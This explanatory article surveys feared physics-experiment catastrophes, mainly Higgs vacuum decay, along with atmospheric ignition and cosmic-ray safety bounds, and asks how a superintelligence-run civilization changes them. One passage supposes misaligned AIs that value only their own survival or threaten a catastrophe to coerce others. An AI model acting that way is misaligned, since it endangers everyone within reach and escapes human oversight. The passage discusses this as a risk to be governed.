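# Vacuum decay and other feared physics-experiment disasters in a civilization run by superintelligence

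## What are the feared experiments, and what changes when a superintelligence runs them?

A few physics experiments have raised fears that they could start a self-sustaining process that would spread beyond the apparatus and destroy the planet, or much more. These fears are all speculative. Kent (2003) observes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the proposed mechanisms generally depend on things nobody has ever detected, though established physics does not obviously rule them out. So far the question has concerned only a handful of machines built by humans. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, might build much larger accelerators and try experiments no human physicist has thought of. Whether a civilization run by such an AI could cause a disaster of this kind, by accident or on purpose,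 depends partly on physics and partly on how the builders make decisions.

### Fields, vacuum and collision energy

In modern physics, particles are ripples in fields that fill all of space. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares each field to a switch on a control panel, where jiggling the electron switch makes an electron appear. Moving a field away from its resting value takes energy, and the heavier the particle, the more it takes. The vacuum is the state of the fields with no particles in it. Most fields have the value zero there, but the Higgs field, on which the masses of the other elementary particles depend, does not. Another setting of the fields, also free of particles, might have less energy. If so, our vacuum is metastable (or "false"), meaning that small disturbances leave it intact but it could change into the lower-energy one. Whether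 such a setting exists depends on the Higgs potential, the curve that relates the field's value to its energy.

Particle physicists measure energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt; a GeV is a billion electronvolts and a TeV is a thousand billion. A proton at rest has an energy of 0.938 GeV. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, has a design collision energy of 14 TeV, which CERN's *LHC the guide* (2017) converts into about two millionths of a joule. A one-kilogram weight that falls one metre releases 9.8 joules. The LHC is unusual because it concentrates energy so tightly. CERN's *LHC Glossary* equates 1 TeV with the energy of motion of a flying mosquito, and notes that the LHC squeezes energy into a space about a million million times smaller than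 the mosquito. The Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10^19 GeV, where quantum effects of gravity should become strong, is roughly the energy in a full tank of petrol, but it is difficult to give all of that energy to a pair of particles.

What a collision can produce depends on the collision energy, that is, the energy available in the centre-of-mass frame, in which the total momentum is zero. When a beam hits a target at rest, the debris has to carry the beam's momentum onward, and the energy tied up in that forward motion cannot go into making anything new. For a beam particle of energy E and a target particle of mass m, with E far above the rest energy of either, the result is

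E_cm = sqrt(2 E m c^2)

where c is the speed of light. Two similar beams that meet head-on have no net momentum, and the collision energy is simply 2E. The square root is severe. A hundredfold increase in beam energy yields only ten times the collision energy, which is why, according to the University of Manchester's *Targets*, a page of lecture notes, almost all modern machines collide beams. Brüning, Giovannozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Colliders for particle physics*, calculate that matching the LHC with a stationary target would take a beam of about 10^8 GeV, some 15,000 times the energy of the LHC's own beams. A single LHC beam fired into hydrogen at rest would give only about 115 GeV. Cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach us from space, mostly strike matter that is more or less at rest, so their enormous energies shrink in the same way when one compares them with a collider's.

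Collision energy determines which processes are possible, and the number of collisions determines how many chances a rare process has to occur. CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade meant to produce more collisions. From 2030, the machine's luminosity, which determines the collision rate, should reach up to ten times its original design value.

### The hazards and their reach

Vacuum decay would start in a small bubble of lower-energy vacuum. If the bubble were large enough to grow, it would expand at nearly the speed of light and leave no matter as we know it inside. A strangelet, a hypothetical lump of up, down and strange quarks, might convert the ordinary nuclei it touched into more of itself. A microscopic black hole that failed to evaporate might gradually swallow the planet where it was made. An attempt to create a new universe by forcing a tiny region of space to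 inflate might damage the space around it. If our world is a computer simulation, an experiment might crash it or prompt whoever runs it to switch it off. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to writing on the far future of the universe, notes that researchers usually discuss strangelets and miniature black holes together with vacuum decay.

These disasters differ greatly in reach. Strangelets and black holes can consume only the matter that comes to them, so the likely loss is one planet. People on other planets would survive, and a cautious experimenter with spacecraft could run the experiment in an uninhabited star system. A vacuum decay bubble would destroy everything it reached, and distance would only delay it, except for very distant galaxies, which the expansion of space carries away faster than the bubble could follow. Scientific American recounts physicist Ashoke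 Sen's 2015 proposal that humanity might outlive vacuum decay by spreading so widely that this expansion would put some settlements beyond the reach of any one bubble.

Some of the hazards do not fit neatly into one class. A black hole too small to consume a planet might still seed vacuum decay. A new universe would threaten ours only if it grew into our space instead of pinching off from it. The end of a simulation would destroy everything in it at once, without having to spread.

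The difference in reach hardly matters for humanity in 2026, because everyone lives on the same planet. A civilization settled around many stars could survive a strangelet as a terrible local accident. It would still be as exposed to vacuum decay as we are, with far more to lose.

### The first case: igniting the atmosphere

Physicists first took a fear of this sort seriously during the Second World War. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes a 1942 meeting in Berkeley at which Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb might start a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei would fuse and heat the air around them, causing more fusion, until the reaction spread around the globe. There was a similar worry about hydrogen in the oceans. The idea had also come up in Germany. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire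 with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who recalled that Werner Heisenberg would not say with certainty that physicists could keep a chain reaction under control.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller himself wrote up the analysis in 1946, the year after the first bomb test, although theorists had done the relevant calculations before the test. It compares energy gains with losses, because burning can spread only if each newly heated layer of air produces more energy than it loses. Nitrogen fusion yields fast particles, which share their energy with the surrounding nuclei and electrons. The electrons quickly radiate their share away, and air is too transparent to hold the radiation in. Where measurements were missing, the three physicists chose the assumption that made disaster most likely, for instance that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they come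 close enough to touch. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed in very hot air, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat the air that much. Air that hot would also lose energy in another way, because light that scatters off hot electrons picks up energy from them and carries it away.

Kent considers this a fairly definitive refutation but notes the reservations at its end. The three physicists left open a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed, and they called for further work because their argument was complex and its experimental basis poor. They did not estimate the risk of catastrophe or provide any basis for others to do so.

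In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck described in *The American Weekly* a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led the bomb project's Metallurgical Laboratory. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of vaporizing the Earth above about three in a million, but the result was slightly lower and the project continued. Kent could not understand how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, and in April 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, the wartime head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe answered through an intermediary that the 1946 analysis was definitive and allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because no plausible process could bring about the necessary conditions. He thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". When the radiation physicist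 Horace Dudley revived the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the 1970s, Bethe had replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities".

Bethe was surely right that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the air. Even the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, which was 1,500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs combined, according to Inside Science, did not do so. But reconciling "impossible" with "distant probability" still requires separating what an argument concludes from the chance that the argument contains a mistake.

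Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account of the three-in-a-million figure. Kent infers from this that Compton did give the figure and did regard a real risk of that size as roughly the limit of what the war effort could justify. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. Nobody outside the project had a say in this, and most of the public first heard of the danger from Buck, fourteen years after the test.

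### What a superintelligent civilization changes

Three things would change: the energies and configurations experimenters could reach, how confident they could be in their theories, and who decides whether to run the experiments.

Writers on advanced civilizations usually rank them on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilization commands power on the scale of its planet, a Type II civilization the output of its star, and a Type III civilization that of its galaxy. Lacki (2015), in *SETI at Planck Energy*, uses a continuous version that goes back to Carl Sagan:

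K = 2 + 0.1 log10(L / L_sun)

Here L is the power the civilization uses and L_sun is the output of the Sun, about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Each whole step on the scale is a factor of ten billion. Humanity, at very roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, is near 0.7. Lacki is interested in accelerators that reach the Planck energy. An electrostatic accelerator of that kind would have to be more than ten times as long as the Sun's radius, because the stronger electric field needed for a shorter one would break down into electrons and positrons. It would also need two beams, because a single particle with the Planck energy striking a proton at rest would produce a collision energy of only a few billion GeV.

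A superintelligence's understanding of matter may be a more important difference than the raw energy it can use. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) argues that nature tries out arrangements of matter at random, and there are so many that billions of years cover only a minute fraction of them. Our survival so far is therefore weak evidence that no easily made destructive state of matter exists, and someone who understood matter deeply could go straight to the dangerous arrangements. Nielsen imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium under a thin coat of oxide. Fire would be practically unknown there, and the inhabitants would find the idea of a burning world absurd until they had learned enough chemistry to ignite theirs with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nothing suggests that the vacuum resembles magnesium sand, and Nielsen does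 not claim that destabilizing states of matter are likely. But the example shows why a long record without accidents is weaker evidence about deliberate experiments than about random collisions.

Better understanding ought to make experiments safer too. Human physicists rely on the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles and forces, which gives meaningless results at the Planck energy. A superintelligence might have a theory that works there, and might use it to show that the feared process always loses more energy than it gains, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did for igniting the atmosphere. But people mostly build accelerators to explore conditions where they do not trust their theory. They can still have good grounds for ruling out a catastrophe without knowing what the experiment will find, provided those grounds do not depend on the part of the theory under test. How far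 a superintelligence could trust such grounds depends on the chance that its own reasoning contains an error.

Someone must also decide whether an experiment is safe enough to run. Kent complained that the physicists and administrators who approved a collider at Brookhaven in the United States had used their own risk criteria. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits beforehand, with experts who had no stake in the experiment taking part in the debate. In a civilization run by superintelligence, the decision might rest with human institutions that take an AI's advice, with one AI, or with many AIs that do not answer to each other. Some of these AIs might be misaligned, with goals their makers did not intend. A misaligned AI might value its own survival but no one else's, or it might threaten a catastrophe to coerce others. If a reckless experiment endangered only one planet, others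 could move away. They could not escape vacuum decay that way, so a single group with the right equipment could decide for everyone within the bubble's reach.

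## Is our vacuum the lowest one, and what would its decay do?

Vacuum decay can happen only if our vacuum is metastable, and nobody has settled whether it is. The Standard Model, with its constants set to their measured values, points to a lower vacuum at enormous values of the Higgs field. It also predicts that our vacuum will last vastly longer than the present age of the universe. Both results depend on extending the theory far beyond the energies the LHC tests, and the lifetime calculation extends it to energies more than ten trillion times higher.

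### The critical bubble

*Fate of the false vacuum* (Coleman, 1977) compares vacuum decay to the boiling of a superheated liquid. Thermal fluctuations constantly form small bubbles of vapour in such a liquid, and most of them shrink away because their surface adds more energy than their interior removes. Occasionally a bubble is large enough to grow, and it expands until the liquid has turned to vapour. In vacuum decay, quantum fluctuations form the bubbles instead.

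Suppose a spherical bubble of lower vacuum has radius R. In its wall the field passes from one vacuum to the other, at a cost of σ units of energy per unit area. The two vacua differ in energy density by ΔV. Compared with undisturbed space, the bubble's energy is

E(R) = 4π R^2 σ − (4/3)π R^3 ΔV

The wall's cost grows with the square of the radius and the gain inside with the cube. The cost is therefore larger in a small bubble and the gain in a big one. In between, the energy reaches a maximum where its slope is zero:

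dE/dR = 8π R σ − 4π R^2 ΔV = 0, which gives R_c = 2σ/ΔV

A bubble smaller than R_c lowers its energy by shrinking, and a bigger one by growing, so this is the radius of the critical bubble. Putting R_c back into the first formula gives the height of the energy barrier:

E_c = 16π σ^3/ΔV^2 − (32/3)π σ^3/ΔV^2 = 16π σ^3 / (3 ΔV^2)

Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, derives the same radius and barrier from the wall's equation of motion. The formulas assume the wall is thin compared with the bubble, which is accurate when the two vacua have nearly the same energy.

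### Tunnelling through the barrier

Empty space has no spare energy to supply E_c. But in quantum mechanics, a particle without enough energy to climb over a barrier has a small chance of appearing on the far side, and a field can tunnel in the same way. Energy is conserved, so the bubble must appear with zero total energy. Setting E(R) to zero gives a radius of R_0 = 3σ/ΔV, 1.5 times that of the critical bubble. The bubble starts at rest and then expands.

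Coleman wrote the number of such events per unit of volume and time as

Γ/V = A e^(−B)

The exponent B measures how hard the barrier is to cross. Strumia adds up the contributions of all the radii between zero and R_0 that a bubble could not have without borrowing energy:

B = (2/ħ) ∫ (4π R^2 σ/c) sqrt(1 − R^2/R_0^2) dR = 27π^2 σ^4 / (2ħc ΔV^3)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Because B sits in an exponent, modest changes in the wall or the energy difference change the rate beyond recognition. Doubling σ multiplies B by sixteen. If B was 100 before, the exponential factor drops from about 10^−43 to about 10^−695. The factor A matters much less.

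A long lifetime against tunnelling does not by itself rule out artificial decay, since an experiment might supply the missing energy.

### Why the Higgs field might have a lower vacuum

Physicists express the value of the Higgs field in GeV, and today it is about 246 GeV everywhere. At much larger values, which we can call h, the potential is approximately

V(h) = λ h^4 / 4

Here λ is the Higgs self-coupling, the strength with which the field acts on itself. If λ were a fixed positive number, the curve would rise forever and there would be no lower vacuum. The introductory review *False vacuum decay* (2022) therefore attributes the instability entirely to quantum corrections, which make λ change with energy, or "run". At field value h, the relevant energy is roughly h itself.

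Bednyakov, Fedoruk and Kazakov (2025), in *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM*, give the equations for this running. The most important terms for λ are

dλ / d(ln μ) = (24λ^2 + 12λ y^2 − 6y^4) / (16π^2)

where μ is the energy and y is the strength of the top quark's coupling to the Higgs field. The top quark is the heaviest known elementary particle, and Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, put y at 0.967. With λ at about 0.12, its value near 200 GeV, the two positive terms come to about 1.7 and the negative one to about 5.2. So λ falls as the energy rises. The strong force, which binds quarks together, slows the fall because it makes y shrink with energy. A lighter top quark or a stronger strong force would thus help to keep λ positive.

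With the measured constants, λ reaches zero near 10^10 GeV, the instability scale, and the potential turns downward. *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Hiller, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) places the point where the potential becomes negative higher, at 2 to 5 × 10^11 GeV, depending on which corrections are included. The exact figure also depends on a mathematical convention. According to *The Signals of Doomsday I* (2025), this scale marks only the start of the descent. The lower vacuum would lie at much larger field values.

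### How strongly the measurements disfavour stability

Hiller and colleagues started with the 2024 averages of the Particle Data Group, the collaboration that compiles particle measurements. They varied one quantity at a time and calculated how much it would have to change for the vacuum to be absolutely stable.

| Quantity | Measured value | Needed for stability | Distance in standard deviations |
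|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs mass | 125.20 ± 0.11 GeV | above 127.85 GeV | 24.0 |
| Strong coupling | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | above 0.1213 | 3.7 |
| Top mass, from production rates | 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV | below 171.10 GeV | 1.9 |
| Top mass, from decay products | 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV | below 171.10 GeV | 5.1 |

The last two rows concern the same particle, the top quark, but lead to very different conclusions. Physicists can derive its "pole mass", which has a definite meaning in the theory, from the rate at which collisions produce top quarks. They get a more precise number by reconstructing top quarks from their decay products, but this requires matching the data to computer simulations, so the number they get is a setting of the simulation program. *Stability of the Higgs Potential in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Steudtner, 2024) cites an estimate that this setting differs from the pole mass by about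 0.5 GeV, and Baer and Barger give 0.6 to 0.9 GeV. A correction of 0.9 GeV towards stability would remove about three of the 5.1 standard deviations. The figure of 1.9 is safer to rely on, and it is well short of the five standard deviations that particle physicists usually require for a discovery.

The newest results disagree on whether our vacuum is stable or metastable. Baer and Barger use a stability limit of 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV for the top quark's pole mass, above which the vacuum would be metastable. The average they quote from production rates, 172.1 ± 0.6 GeV, is above this limit but within one standard deviation of it. A value from CMS, one of the two large general-purpose detectors at the LHC, is below it, at 170.5 ± 0.8 GeV. The CMS analysis left out some of the forces between slow-moving top quarks and antiquarks, and including them would raise the result by about 1 GeV, almost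 exactly to the limit. Ball, ter Hoeve and Stegeman allowed for toponium, a short-lived pairing of a top quark and its antiquark, and found 172.81 ± 0.26 GeV, which is about 2.6 standard deviations on the metastable side. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) concludes that present measurements cannot exclude stability.

If the Standard Model is complete, our vacuum is more likely to be metastable than stable, but this is by no means certain. Hiller and colleagues estimate that excluding stability at five standard deviations would require reducing the uncertainty in the top mass to 0.2 or 0.3 GeV, provided the central values don't change. An electron–positron collider that produced top quarks could measure the mass to better than 0.1 GeV. According to Strumia, such a machine would fit in the tunnel built for LEP, the electron–positron collider that preceded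 the LHC. A superintelligent civilization could therefore answer this part of the question with a collider no larger than LEP.

### How long a metastable vacuum would last

The thin-wall formula for B does not suit the Higgs field, because the lower vacuum could be far deeper than ours. The exponent in this case is approximately

B = 8π^2 / (3|λ|)

with λ taken at its most negative. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017), in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, found a minimum of −0.0138 at about 3 × 10^17 GeV. That makes B about 1,900 and the exponential factor 10^−826. Their contribution was to calculate the rest of the rate properly. The simplified Higgs potential looks the same at every scale, so bubbles of every size contribute, and earlier calculations gave an infinite answer unless someone cut them off by hand. Andreassen and colleagues showed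 that higher-order quantum corrections make the sum finite.

Their 2017 text gives a lifetime of 10^161 years, and more than 10^65 years with 95% confidence. Lifetime here is the fourth root of 1/(Γ/V), where Γ/V is the decay rate per unit volume. This is roughly the time after which one expects a single bubble in a region whose size in light years equals its age in years. They estimate a 10^−606 chance that a bubble has already formed where it could have reached us by now. Given the other constants as measured in 2017, decay would be likely by now only if the top quark weighed more than about 177.7 GeV.

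Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, corrected a counting error in this kind of calculation and used newer measurements. They obtain 10^−871 bubbles per billion years in a cube a billion parsecs (3.26 billion light years) on a side. By the definition of Andreassen and colleagues, that is a lifetime of about 10^227 years. The correction alone made decay about a million times more likely, which is a tiny change on this scale. Raising the top quark's mass by one standard deviation increases the rate by a factor of 10^175, but the vacuum still lasts far longer than the universe has existed. The next good measurement of the top quark may change the exponent in the decay rate by a hundred or more, but no mass near the measured one makes spontaneous decay a practical concern.

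### Can we trust the extrapolation?

All these figures assume that no unknown particle or force matters below the Planck energy. But the Standard Model is incomplete, since it does not include gravity or explain dark matter. Many of the experts surveyed in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) distrusted the prediction of metastability for this reason.

Steudtner describes several ways in which a single new kind of particle could stabilize the Higgs potential. A particle without spin that interacts with the Higgs field adds a positive term to the running of λ. New quarks would work less directly. They would keep the strong force stronger at high energies, which would weaken the top quark's coupling and so reduce its downward pull on λ. Some of these particles could be light enough for present colliders to find. Baer and Barger note that λ cannot turn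 negative in this way in the simplest version of supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a partner. But other fields in that theory may have dangerous minima.

Unknown physics could equally shorten the vacuum's lifetime. *Saving or Destroying the Universe with Axion-Like Particles* (2025) examines one class of hypothetical light particles and limits how strongly they can interact with known ones by requiring that our vacuum outlive the present age of the universe. Andreassen and colleagues argue more generally that particles far too heavy for any collider to make could speed up the decay. Such particles usually have little effect at low energies, but tunnelling follows the easiest route, and they could open an easier one. The paper concludes that there is no sensible way to set a lower bound on the vacuum's lifetime once unknown physics is allowed for. Its figure of 10^65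 years assumes the Standard Model and may not hold for the real universe.

### The case for many vacua

String theory gives a reason unrelated to the top quark to suspect that our vacuum is not the lowest. In this theory, elementary particles are vibrations of tiny strings, which need more dimensions than the three of space and one of time that we see. The extra dimensions must be curled up very small. They can take many shapes, and fields resembling magnetic fields can thread through them in different amounts. Each stable arrangement is a vacuum with its own particles, forces and energy density.

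In 2000 Raphael Bousso and Joseph Polchinski showed how quickly the number of possible vacua grows. If there are 500 independent fluxes, as physicists call these threading fields, and each can take ten values, there are 10^500 combinations. Among so many vacua, a few should have an energy density as tiny as ours by chance. This appeals to some physicists because they have no other good explanation for the weakness of dark energy, the slight positive energy of empty space that speeds up the expansion of the universe. But string theory also contains vacua with zero or negative energy, so if the argument is right, ours is almost certainly metastable, even if some new particle stabilizes the Higgs potential.

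No experiment has confirmed string theory, and string theorists disagree about whether it allows long-lived vacua with positive energy. Cumrun Vafa and others conjectured in 2018 that it does not, in which case dark energy would have to be a slowly changing field. We also can't infer how fast our vacuum would decay from the number of vacua, because the rate depends on the barriers around ours. The argument makes a lower vacuum more plausible, but it doesn't show how much energy an experiment would need to reach one.

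### Inside the bubble

Suppose that a large enough bubble did form. Coleman calculated that its wall accelerates steadily, so that by the time its radius is R it moves at

v = c sqrt(1 − R_0^2/R^2)

When the bubble has grown to ten times its original radius, R_0, its wall is travelling at 99.5% of the speed of light, c. Since R_0 is probably smaller than an atomic nucleus, the wall reaches this speed almost at once. Light from the bubble's birth would arrive only about R_0/c ahead of the wall, which is 3 × 10^−24 seconds for a radius of 10^−15 metres, so nobody in its path would have any useful warning. In the thin-wall case, all the energy that the decay releases goes into the wall, and the space behind it is empty.

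The particles that make up matter would change as the wall passed. Elementary particles that get their mass from the Higgs field have masses proportional to the field's value. If that value rose from 246 GeV to 10^17 GeV and the couplings stayed the same, an electron would weigh about 2 × 10^11 GeV, hundreds of billions of times as much as a proton does now. Quarks would grow heavier by the same factor. Atoms and nuclei as we know them could not exist. Decay into another of string theory's vacua might change the forces as well.

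Gravity would then finish the destruction. Coleman and De Luccia (1980), in *Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay*, pointed out that although gravity is negligible when a subnuclear bubble forms, it cannot stay negligible. The energy released grows with the cube of the radius, and so does the size of the black hole that this much energy could make. The two radii become equal at

Λ = sqrt(3c^4 / (8πG ΔV))

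where G is Newton's constant. For an energy difference of one GeV^4, in the units particle physicists use for energy density, Λ is 0.8 kilometres. If our vacuum has an energy close to zero, the lower one has negative energy, and space with negative energy expands for a while and then contracts. Coleman and De Luccia showed that small irregularities would turn the contraction into complete gravitational collapse. It would take about as long as light needs to travel the distance Λ, which is microseconds or less. A Higgs vacuum as deep as the Standard Model suggests would collapse much faster still. They had hoped that a new vacuum might in time support "at least some structures capable of knowing joy", and concluded that it could not.

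Gravity can also prevent decay. Negative energy curves the space inside a bubble so that it holds less volume for a given surface area. If the energy released per unit volume, ΔV, is small enough, no bubble can release enough energy to form its wall. For a vacuum of zero energy and a thin wall, Coleman and De Luccia found that this happens when ΔV is no more than 6πGσ^2/c^4, where σ is the wall's energy per unit area. Banks (2002), in *Heretics of the False Vacuum*, argues that in a quantum theory of gravity, decay into a stable vacuum of zero or negative energy never occurs. If decay leads to collapse instead, Banks suspects that the whole picture is inconsistent. Theorists have no agreed theory of quantum gravity to settle the question, and most calculations of the lifetime still follow Coleman's method.

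The collapse inside the bubble would not protect anyone outside, because the wall would keep spreading at almost the speed of light. The wall's positive energy exactly balances the negative energy inside, so the bubble as a whole exerts no gravitational pull on its surroundings or its own outer edge.

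## Which collisions has nature already tested, and how far beyond them could a civilization go?

If a bubble of lower-energy vacuum had formed anywhere in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light has had time to reach us, it would have destroyed us by now. So no high-energy collision in that region produced one. The cosmic-ray argument compares the number of these collisions with the number an accelerator would make. It relies on our survival as evidence, although we could not have observed any other outcome.

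### One cosmic ray against a proton at rest

The most energetic cosmic ray on record reached the Fly's Eye detector in Utah in 1991. Bird, Corbató and colleagues put its energy at (3.2 ± 0.9) × 10^11 GeV in *Detection of a Cosmic Ray with Measured Energy Well Beyond the Expected Spectral Cutoff*. That is 51 joules in a single particle, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight five metres. The second most energetic, which its discoverers named Amaterasu, had about 2.4 × 10^11 GeV, according to *Where Did the Amaterasu Particle Come From?* (2023).

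Suppose the record holder was a proton and hit another proton at rest. The formula for a stationary target gives

E_cm = sqrt(2 × 3.2 × 10^11 × 0.938) ≈ 7.7 × 10^5 GeV

or 770 TeV. Only about two millionths of the particle's energy was available to make anything new, but that is still some 57 times the 13.6 TeV that the LHC reached in its latest run.

It may well not have been a proton. A cosmic ray that enters the atmosphere sets off a shower of secondary particles, and the shower of a heavy nucleus peaks higher up than a proton's. *Depth of Maximum of Air-Shower Profiles above 10^17.7 eV* (2026) reports 17 years of such measurements from the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina and finds that the average mass of cosmic rays rises with energy above about 2.5 × 10^9 GeV, contrary to the old assumption that the fastest ones are mostly protons. The inference relies on simulated showers, but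 a rival experiment, the Telescope Array in Utah, also finds heavy nuclei using the directions the particles come from. According to *Source models of ultrahigh-energy cosmic rays* (2026), cosmic rays above 10^11 GeV may be heavier than iron.

An iron nucleus divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, or nucleons. If the 1991 particle was iron, each of its nucleons carried 5.7 × 10^9 GeV and would have hit a proton at rest with a collision energy of about 100 TeV, which CERN hopes to reach with its proposed Future Circular Collider. So cosmic rays that strike ordinary matter reach the collision energies of the next generation of machines, but not much higher. *A very high energy hadron collider on the Moon* (Beacham and Zimmermann, 2021) sketches a ring around the Moon, 11,000 km in circumference, with a collision energy of 14,000 TeV. For a machine like that, the argument has to rely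 on collisions between two cosmic rays.

### Counting the head-on collisions

Such encounters are extremely rare, but the universe is large and old. Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, estimated how many have taken place in our past light cone. Let n be the number of cosmic rays per unit volume above some energy E, and σ the cross-section, which is the effective target area that one particle presents to another. A particle moving at the speed of light c meets about nσc others per second, so each unit of volume sees n^2σc collisions per second. If this has gone on for a time T, the region that can have affected us has a volume of about (cT)^3. The total is

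N ≈ n^2 σc × (cT)^3 × T = n^2 σ (cT)^4

Mack and McNees (2018), in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes*, reconstruct the numbers for cosmic rays above 10^11 GeV. The density comes to 1.8 × 10^−23 per cubic metre, or one particle in a cube nearly 40,000 km on a side. For the cross-section, Hut and Rees took roughly the square of the particle's quantum wavelength, 10^−52 square metres. With T equal to ten billion years, cT is 9.5 × 10^25 metres, and

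N ≈ (1.8 × 10^−23)^2 × 10^−52 × (9.5 × 10^25)^4 ≈ 3 × 10^6

Hut and Rees rounded more cautiously and published a figure of 10^5. Mack and McNees repeated the calculation with the Pierre Auger Observatory's data and got only a few thousand, because the flux drops steeply above 3 × 10^10 GeV. It probably drops because protons above that energy lose energy to the faint microwave radiation that fills space, and cannot travel more than a few hundred million light years. That limit also makes it doubtful that such particles are spread evenly through the universe, as the calculation assumes.

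The count depends very strongly on energy. In the approximation that Strumia uses, the number of cosmic rays above energy E falls as 1/E^2. The density enters the formula squared, which contributes a factor of 1/E^4, and the cross-section contributes another 1/E^2. The number of collisions therefore falls as 1/E^6. With Strumia's value for the flux, the formula becomes

N ≈ 10^16 × (10^9 GeV / E)^6

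This gives about ten billion collisions at 10^10 GeV, ten thousand at 10^11 GeV and one near 5 × 10^11 GeV. At 10^12 GeV, there is only a 1% chance that even one has occurred. The simple power law overestimates the number of collisions at the highest energies, where the real flux drops off. The Auger data give a few thousand collisions at 10^11 GeV and one at about 2.5 × 10^11 GeV. By either estimate, natural collisions in open space have tested energies up to somewhere between 10^11 and 10^12 GeV, slightly above the instability scale of the Higgs field.

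Heavy nuclei weaken this result. When two iron nuclei of 10^11 GeV each meet head-on, their nucleons collide at less than 4 × 10^9 GeV, which is below the instability scale. The record at 10^10 GeV therefore depends on how many of the fastest cosmic rays are protons. *Exploring memory-burdened primordial black holes with ultra-high-energy cosmic-rays* (2026) takes 10% as the largest proton fraction that present data allow above 5 × 10^9 GeV. At that fraction, one pair in a hundred consists of two protons, which leaves about a hundred million collisions at 10^10 GeV. If there are hardly any protons, the record falls a little short of the instability scale. In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut recalls concluding in 1984 that it would be worth finding out what the highest-energy cosmic rays consist of. The composition found since then is less reassuring than the protons assumed in the original estimate.

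Nature has produced far more collisions at lower energies. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a safety review of the Brookhaven collider, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues applied the same method to heavy nuclei. They estimated that 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei have already occurred at energies above 100 GeV per nucleon. Safety reviews of real colliders also draw on cosmic rays that strike the Moon and the stars, where collision energies are lower because the target is stationary.

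### Collisions inside the sources

Cosmic rays are probably far more crowded where they originate than in the space between galaxies. Because the collision rate depends on the square of the density, crowding raises the total number of collisions even if the number of particles stays the same. Strumia calculates the size of this increase for several possible sources.

The smallest candidate sources are magnetars, neutron stars with very strong magnetic fields. If they accelerate particles within a region of about 10 km during the ten thousand years that their fields last, there have been 10^38 times as many collisions as the estimate for open space suggests. If much of the acceleration happens in the first ten seconds after the star collapses, the factor is 10^59. For the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies, the factor would be 10^28 if they accelerate particles close to the hole,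 but only a million if they do so over millions of light years. Nobody has identified the sources, so all these factors remain possible. Strumia finds that a boost of 10^20, modest by these standards, would bring the highest collision energy clearly above the instability scale.

The collisions also have to be violent, and two particles streaming outward side by side collide gently however much energy each has. Strumia averages over all angles and considers the geometry favourable, because particles falling in would meet the jets coming out. That is plausible, but it is another assumption about objects whose workings astronomers don't understand well.

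Collisions inside the sources of cosmic rays probably add far more to the number of natural collisions than to their maximum energy. Particles there may have more energy than any that reach us, because they may not yet have lost any to the microwave radiation. But a magnetic field can accelerate only particles that it can hold, and Lacki notes that the fields of known astrophysical objects limit nucleons to about 10^12 GeV. Two such nucleons would collide at 2 × 10^12 GeV at most. We know of no natural collisions between that energy and the Planck energy, which is almost seven powers of ten higher.

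Strumia also counted collisions of more than two particles, since a critical bubble in the Higgs field would contain on the order of 1,000 Higgs bosons. Under the most generous assumptions about magnetars, three cosmic rays have collided at a single point with energies near the instability scale. Each additional particle divides the estimated number of collisions by roughly 10^45. Even a starting count of 10^59 falls below one after two such divisions, so a collision of 1,000 such particles has never happened in our past light cone.

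### How large would the accelerator have to be?

A ring collider bends its particles with magnets, so for a given magnetic field, the energy they can reach is proportional to the ring's radius. In *The Case for Space-Based Particle Colliders* (2026), Danchev, Dyer and colleagues, who all work for the satellite maker EnduroSat, propose a ring of satellites around the Earth. At an altitude of 1,000 km and with fairly weak magnets, it could reach a collision energy of 6.2 × 10^6 GeV. But charged particles radiate energy when their path bends, and this ring would lose 162 billion watts that way. The energy lost per lap grows with the fourth power of the particles' energy.

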